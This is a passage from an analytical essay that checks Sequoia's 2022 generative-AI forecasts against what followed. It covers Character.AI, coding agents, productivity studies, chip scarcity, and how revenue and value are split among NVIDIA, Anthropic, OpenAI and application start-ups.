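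Character.AI, co-founded by Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, fared worst of the products that Huang and Grady praised in their 2023 review. They reported that its sessions averaged two hours, treated this as evidence of a killer app, and exempted AI companions from their complaint about weak daily use. The company later faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

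The two-hour figure was a good measure of how strongly the product held people's attention, but it didn't show whether the time did them any good. For lonely or very young users, a long session may be a warning sign. Huang and Grady's figure for Copilot, a 55% gain in efficiency, was at least meant to measure a benefit to the user.

### Coding without programmers

Huang and Grady wrote that learning to prompt "may become the ultimate high-level programming language." High-level languages let programmers write something closer to human speech than to machine instructions, and plain English would be the last step in that direction.

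Vibe coding has fulfilled the prediction in the sense that people can now get an app without writing code. But a prompt is less exact than a program. Like a client's brief, it leaves gaps, and the model fills them with guesses that may differ from one attempt to the next. A user who can't read code can check that the buttons work and the colours are right, but will find it much harder to check whether strangers can access the app's customer data.

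It is less clear that consumers have become the bigger market. In early 2026 OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users and ChatGPT more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*. Even if none of the Codex users could program, there would be only about one of them for every 450 ChatGPT users. This comparison leaves out people who build software with rival tools or in ChatGPT itself, and Codex was growing fast. Still, most people don't seem to want new software very often. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025) quotes Huang as saying in May 2025 that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", but the demand may have come largely from people who already programmed for a living.

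### From drafts to agents

An agent needs much less of the user's attention than a drafting tool, because it can use other software and choose its own next step. In Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Huang expect the "talkers" of 2023 and 2024 to be replaced by "doers" in 2026 and 2027. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to figure things out, and say long-horizon agents, which keep working on a task for a long time, already have it. They admit this is an investor's definition and won't settle philosophical debates.

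They build it from three ingredients. A model gets knowledge from its initial training, which was enough for the first ChatGPT. It reasons better when it can compute for longer before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did in late 2024. The third ingredient is iteration, the ability to act, notice a mistake and try again. Developers achieve this partly by training models to stay on track and partly by adding a "harness", the software around a model that, for example, passes its notes from one stage of a long job to the next.

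The main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, but can't tell from them who is good, so it looks at conference talks on YouTube. It then checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter and which have been posting less lately, perhaps because they are unhappy at work. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email to her.

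This explains well how an agent differs from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that agents can recruit. Grady and Huang don't say whether the candidate replied, or whether a human recruiter would have picked her. Someone who posts less could just as easily have a new baby as want to leave their job. Grady and Huang concede that agents invent facts, lose track of context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach.

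The 2022 essay foresaw this change only in part. Huang and Grady had allowed for AI taking over whole functions, but they pictured a person who asks for a piece of work, reviews it and asks again. The essay never describes a model searching the web, running a program or choosing its own next step. By their 2023 review they had noticed the omission. They described systems that use outside tools and solve problems from end to end, and suggested that companies could hand over whole support tickets. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1* focused on reasoning and agents in 2024, and Huang declared 2026 the year of agents at the firm's April 2026 event, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026).

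Agents may yet make the prediction about specialisation more accurate. Grady and Huang's list of agents that a company can already "hire" includes products for law, medicine, recruitment and chip design, each built for a single line of work. But the same list includes GPT-5.2 and Claude as AI researchers, and general-purpose labs make two of the leading coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. In its programme for DevDay 2026, OpenAI promised to show developers how to give Codex "entire problems and goals" instead of single tasks. It also promised to show a persistent personal agent that helps investigate a 2am outage and keeps the team informed.

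## How much value there would be, and who would capture it

Huang and Grady's forecast of trillions of dollars in value is based on a gain of "at least 10%" for billions of knowledge and creative workers. *Generative AI* gives no calculation, no date and no source for the 10%.

If one billion workers each produced $20,000 of output a year, a 10% gain would be worth $2 trillion a year. Both starting numbers are invented for illustration, but neither is extravagant, so "trillions" follows easily if you accept the 10%.

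The calculation assumes that all billion workers use the tools and that the gain applies to their whole job. It also assumes that employers turn the time saved into extra output, and that customers will buy that output at the old price. If every agency can produce twice as many advertisements, the price of an advertisement will probably fall. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the models.

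It also doesn't show who would benefit. A 10% gain could reach workers as shorter days, employers as profit or customers as lower prices. Huang and Grady made a separate and much less certain claim when they wrote of a "dream" in which economic value would bring "commensurate market cap", meaning that the value of companies would grow in proportion.

### From one task to an economy

Some of the best early evidence for the 10% comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a software company. The company had introduced an assistant, built partly on OpenAI's GPT, that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The tool raised problems solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and less skilled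 agents gained 34%, and the most experienced gained almost nothing.

METR found the opposite among expert programmers in its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Sixteen people is a small sample, and experts working on their own code have the least to gain from an assistant. But the trial is a good reason to distrust estimates based on workers' own reports of time saved.

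In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the margin of error in both groups included no effect. The trial had become hard to run because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This probably removed the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was likely larger, and models have improved a good deal since then.

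Even a solid gain on one task may be a small gain for the economy. A worker who spends a fifth of the week writing and learns to write twice as fast saves 10% of the week. When support agents solve customers' problems faster, the number of problems stays the same, so the company needs fewer agents. The economy gains only if the displaced agents then do other useful work.

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. A 10% gain spread evenly from 2022 to 2030 would add about 1.2 percentage points a year. AI could be contributing that much only if everything else contributed less than one point. The 10% gain is well supported for some kinds of work but unproven for whole economies.

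### The case for applications, step by step

Huang and Grady's argument about who would profit is scattered across the essay. The table lists its steps in order, beside what they wrote in Sequoia Capital's 2023 review. They assumed the last step in 2022 without stating it.

| Step in the 2022 argument | Huang and Grady's view in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Models get cheaper, and access moves towards "free and open source" | Companies cannot get enough chips, and customers pay to skip the queue |
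| Applications therefore multiply | Many parts of the market have "more competition than opportunity", and established companies responded fast |
| The best applications turn use into better models | Still somewhat true, especially where data is specialised and hard to get |
| That advantage lasts | New foundation models may wipe it out, while workflows and networks of users last longer |
| Different companies make the models and the applications | This separation has not cleanly happened, and the most successful products come from companies that do both |

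Huang and Grady write that the best applications have "a chance to become massive," but they don't forecast what model companies would earn. The steps they describe suggest, though they never say so, that application companies would earn more than model companies, because nobody can charge much for models that are nearly free.

The argument also has a gap between its first two steps and the rest. A cheap model lowers costs for a start-up and all its competitors, so without some other advantage, competition will force them to pass the savings on to customers. Most of the argument therefore depends on the data flywheel providing that advantage.

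### Cheaper models and scarce chips

The price of a given level of ability did fall quickly. In Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1*, published in October 2024, Huang and Grady reported that the price per token for GPT-4 had dropped 98% in about a year. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and model companies usually charge by the token.

Customers' bills did not fall in the same way, because agents use many more tokens than chatbots and companies want the newest models. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens its customers use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Price cuts and discounts reduced that revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The revenue still rose by more than $5 billion.

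Open models did become much better. Developers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run and adapt it. In Sequoia's *Own Your Intelligence*, a 2026 guide for founders, Huang calls the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 "extremely good" and close to the frontier. In December 2026 the best open models were still some months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters little for sorting emails, but companies evidently pay a lot for the better model when an agent has to work alone for hours.

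Huang and Grady were most clearly wrong about chips. They had expected computing to get cheaper, but in 2023 many companies could not buy enough of it on reasonable notice. Their colleague David Cahn wrote in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* that the shortage was largely over by June 2024. Two years later, computing was scarce again. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term deals.

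### The flywheel

A start-up might spend months fine-tuning GPT-3 on its users' corrections, then lose its advantage when OpenAI releases a general model that does the job better without those corrections. The start-up's competitors can pay to use the new model the same day. This is why Huang and Grady concluded in 2023 that a company's protection came from its customers, not its data.

By 2026 Huang had partly returned to the original idea, with the "little brain" of 2022 now a "little genius". She says training on open models used to be a "treadmill" because each new closed model erased the gains. She thinks open models are now good enough that a company can start near the frontier and get ahead of it in its own speciality. The company records what an agent did and what the user edited, undid or retried, turns failed tasks into new tests, and uses the results to guide further training.

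Harvey is Huang's main example. Its seven-person research team turned legal work into more than 1,200 test tasks across 24 practice areas, marked against over 75,000 criteria written by experts. Such a test would be hard for an outsider to copy. But Huang gives no scores to show that Harvey's own models beat the best closed ones. She is also promoting a market in which Sequoia has invested, since it backs Fireworks, a company that helps others train and run their own models.

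Her first reason for building a model also makes applications look less attractive. In her opening talk at the same event, Huang said that owning a model was a "must-have" for companies with low or negative margins, because their AI bill grows as their product succeeds. A flywheel that brings in more users doesn't help much if each user costs more than they pay.

### Model companies with applications of their own

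In *Act o1*, Huang and Grady argued that the model and application layers were separating after all. Apart from ChatGPT, they wrote, model companies had largely failed to produce breakout applications. Their researchers had little wish to learn how an insurance office works, and the companies had an economic reason to sell access to their models and leave such details to others.

Coding soon became a large exception. Claude Code and Codex are applications made by the AI labs Anthropic and OpenAI. In Sequoia's guide, Huang writes that the labs are moving into products while application companies are moving into training. But a lab with a large budget can build a code editor more easily than a code editor company can build a leading model.

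The merger also makes the original question harder to answer. Anthropic earns money when a programmer uses Claude Code, which belongs partly to the application layer, and when another company's legal assistant runs on Claude. OpenAI similarly sells both ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models.

### The rival analysis

Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado (2023), partners at Andreessen Horowitz, took a different view in *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?*, published four months after Huang and Grady's essay. They added a third layer, infrastructure, made up of chip makers and the cloud companies that rent out computing, and judged that it was probably the biggest winner so far. Applications were growing fast but had trouble keeping users and standing out, and often had gross margins of only 50–60%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product,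 which here included a large bill for running models.

Bornstein and colleagues estimated that application companies spent 20–40% of their revenue on running and fine-tuning models. When that money went to a model company, about half of it went on to a cloud company, so cloud companies would receive 10–20% of the applications' revenue. That estimate is probably low, since some application companies paid cloud companies directly. But even if all the spending reached cloud companies, they would receive at most 40%, less than the "majority of dollars" that Bornstein and colleagues said infrastructure was capturing. Investors' money presumably explains the difference. Start-ups that trained their own models had raised billions, and they spent up to 80–90% of their early funding rounds on computing.

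Bornstein and colleagues did not firmly predict who would win. They found no lasting, systemic advantage in any layer, because applications used similar models, models were trained on similar data, and cloud providers rented out the same chips. Their description of 2023 has still held up better than the essay's argument. NVIDIA's data-centre business, which they singled out, took in $3.8 billion in the quarter they cited. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 it took in $107.6 billion, about 28 times as much, according to NVIDIA.

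### Revenue, profit and valuation

The latest quarterly results put NVIDIA far ahead of the two leading model companies. Its quarter ended in October, and theirs in September.

| Company | Main business | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chips | $115.8 billion | Profit of $77.5 billion |
| Anthropic | Models and applications | $17 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | Models and applications | $10 billion | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |

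NVIDIA's operating profit was nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. At their third-quarter pace, the two labs would take in about $108 billion a year, roughly 5% of the $2 trillion in the illustration above. So even if the 10% gain were real, most of it would be going to people and companies other than these two labs.

The two labs' losses are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's includes such pay and $2 billion for matching its employees' donations. Without those items, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%, or a profit of around $2.5 billion. OpenAI's loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

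Ranking the companies by valuation gives another result. In November OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for a stock market debut at $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). These valuations were close, although one company had 70% more revenue and far smaller losses. Valuations reflect expectations of future profit. A rise in valuation can even produce a loss on paper. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, had risen in value.

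Anthropic's future profits depend on continued growth. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, roughly 13 years of revenue at its current pace, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters.

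### What would justify the spending

NVIDIA can earn more than its customers' customers because companies buy chips years before the resulting products pay for them. In September 2023 David Cahn estimated how much revenue would eventually be needed to cover this spending. As Fernholz recounts in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*, Cahn started with NVIDIA's annual chip revenue of $50 billion and doubled it, because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled it again to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin, which brought the total to $200 billion.

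Cahn has since repeated the calculation. The result was $600 billion in 2024, $840 billion in 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026, according to his *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). The same calculation using NVIDIA's latest quarter gives about $1.7 trillion.

Each of these totals is the revenue that one year's equipment must bring in over its whole life. If the equipment lasts five years, $1.5 trillion means $300 billion a year, and next year's purchases will need additional revenue. The labs' $108 billion also leaves out what Google and Meta earn by using AI chips to improve products they already sell. Cahn wrote in July that AI coding had made the path to paying for data centres clearer. He put the total revenue required since ChatGPT's launch at roughly $3 trillion.

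In 2024 Cahn argued that overbuilding would mainly hurt investors, because too many data centres would push down the price of computing and so help founders. A lower price would have made the first step of the 2022 argument hold after all. So far the price has not fallen, and Cahn now points to soaring memory prices and rising construction costs.

### Work as a product

Huang and Grady made a stronger case for applications in *Act o1* than they had in 2022, and it hardly relies on the flywheel. A general model lacks information about how a particular company handles refunds or who has to approve a contract. An application company can supply those steps, choose among several models for each one, and add checks that stop the system from breaking the rules. Competition between model companies then lowers the application company's costs.

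Most software companies charge for each user, but Sierra charges for each customer-support problem it resolves and passes the hard ones to a person. Huang and Grady reason that companies like Sierra compete for the trillions of dollars spent on services as well as for software budgets, whereas the move to cloud software was a $350 billion opportunity. The comparison probably overstates AI's opportunity, because customers will expect to pay less for a machine's work than for a person's. If Sierra resolves a complaint for a tenth of the old price, its customers save the other nine-tenths.

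Application companies have still grown quickly. Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. A month later, in Sequoia's *AI in 2026*, Cahn counted nearly a dozen more start-ups on their way past $100 million in revenue, and many of the best had over $1 million in revenue per employee. These figures are for revenue, and private companies seldom publish their profits.

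*Act o1* predicted about 20 application companies with revenue above $1 billion, as in the cloud and mobile eras. Twenty companies at that threshold would have combined revenue of $20 billion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in a single quarter. A venture capital firm that bought into Anysphere early has still made an excellent investment, even if most of the industry's revenue goes elsewhere. Huang and Grady's 2024 claim that applications were the "most interesting layer for venture capital" is easier to defend than the conclusion their 2022 argument implied.

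### Where Sequoia put its money

In 2024, Huang and Grady were scathing about investing in models. They called the model layer the domain of the largest technology companies and of financial investors "wowed by science", adding, "Microeconomics be damned!" Sequoia already held its early stake in OpenAI and also invested in Elon Musk's xAI.

In early 2026, a few months after Grady became joint head of the firm, Sequoia also invested in Anthropic, although venture capital firms usually avoid backing direct competitors. A person familiar with Sequoia's thinking said Anthropic was now so big that the deal was more like buying a stock, according to eWeek's *Sequoia Joins AI Investment in Anthropic*. In May, Sequoia was one of four lead investors in a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Anthropic's announcement.

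Sequoia had earlier turned down Anthropic at a far lower price, according to Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. Sequoia first bought in at a valuation of $380 billion, then put more than $2 billion into the May round. On paper, the first purchase more than doubled in value within about three months. The delay was expensive, and Sequoia's preference for applications may have contributed to it. The Information, however, attributes the caution to Grady's predecessor, Roelof Botha, who was sceptical of model companies' prices.
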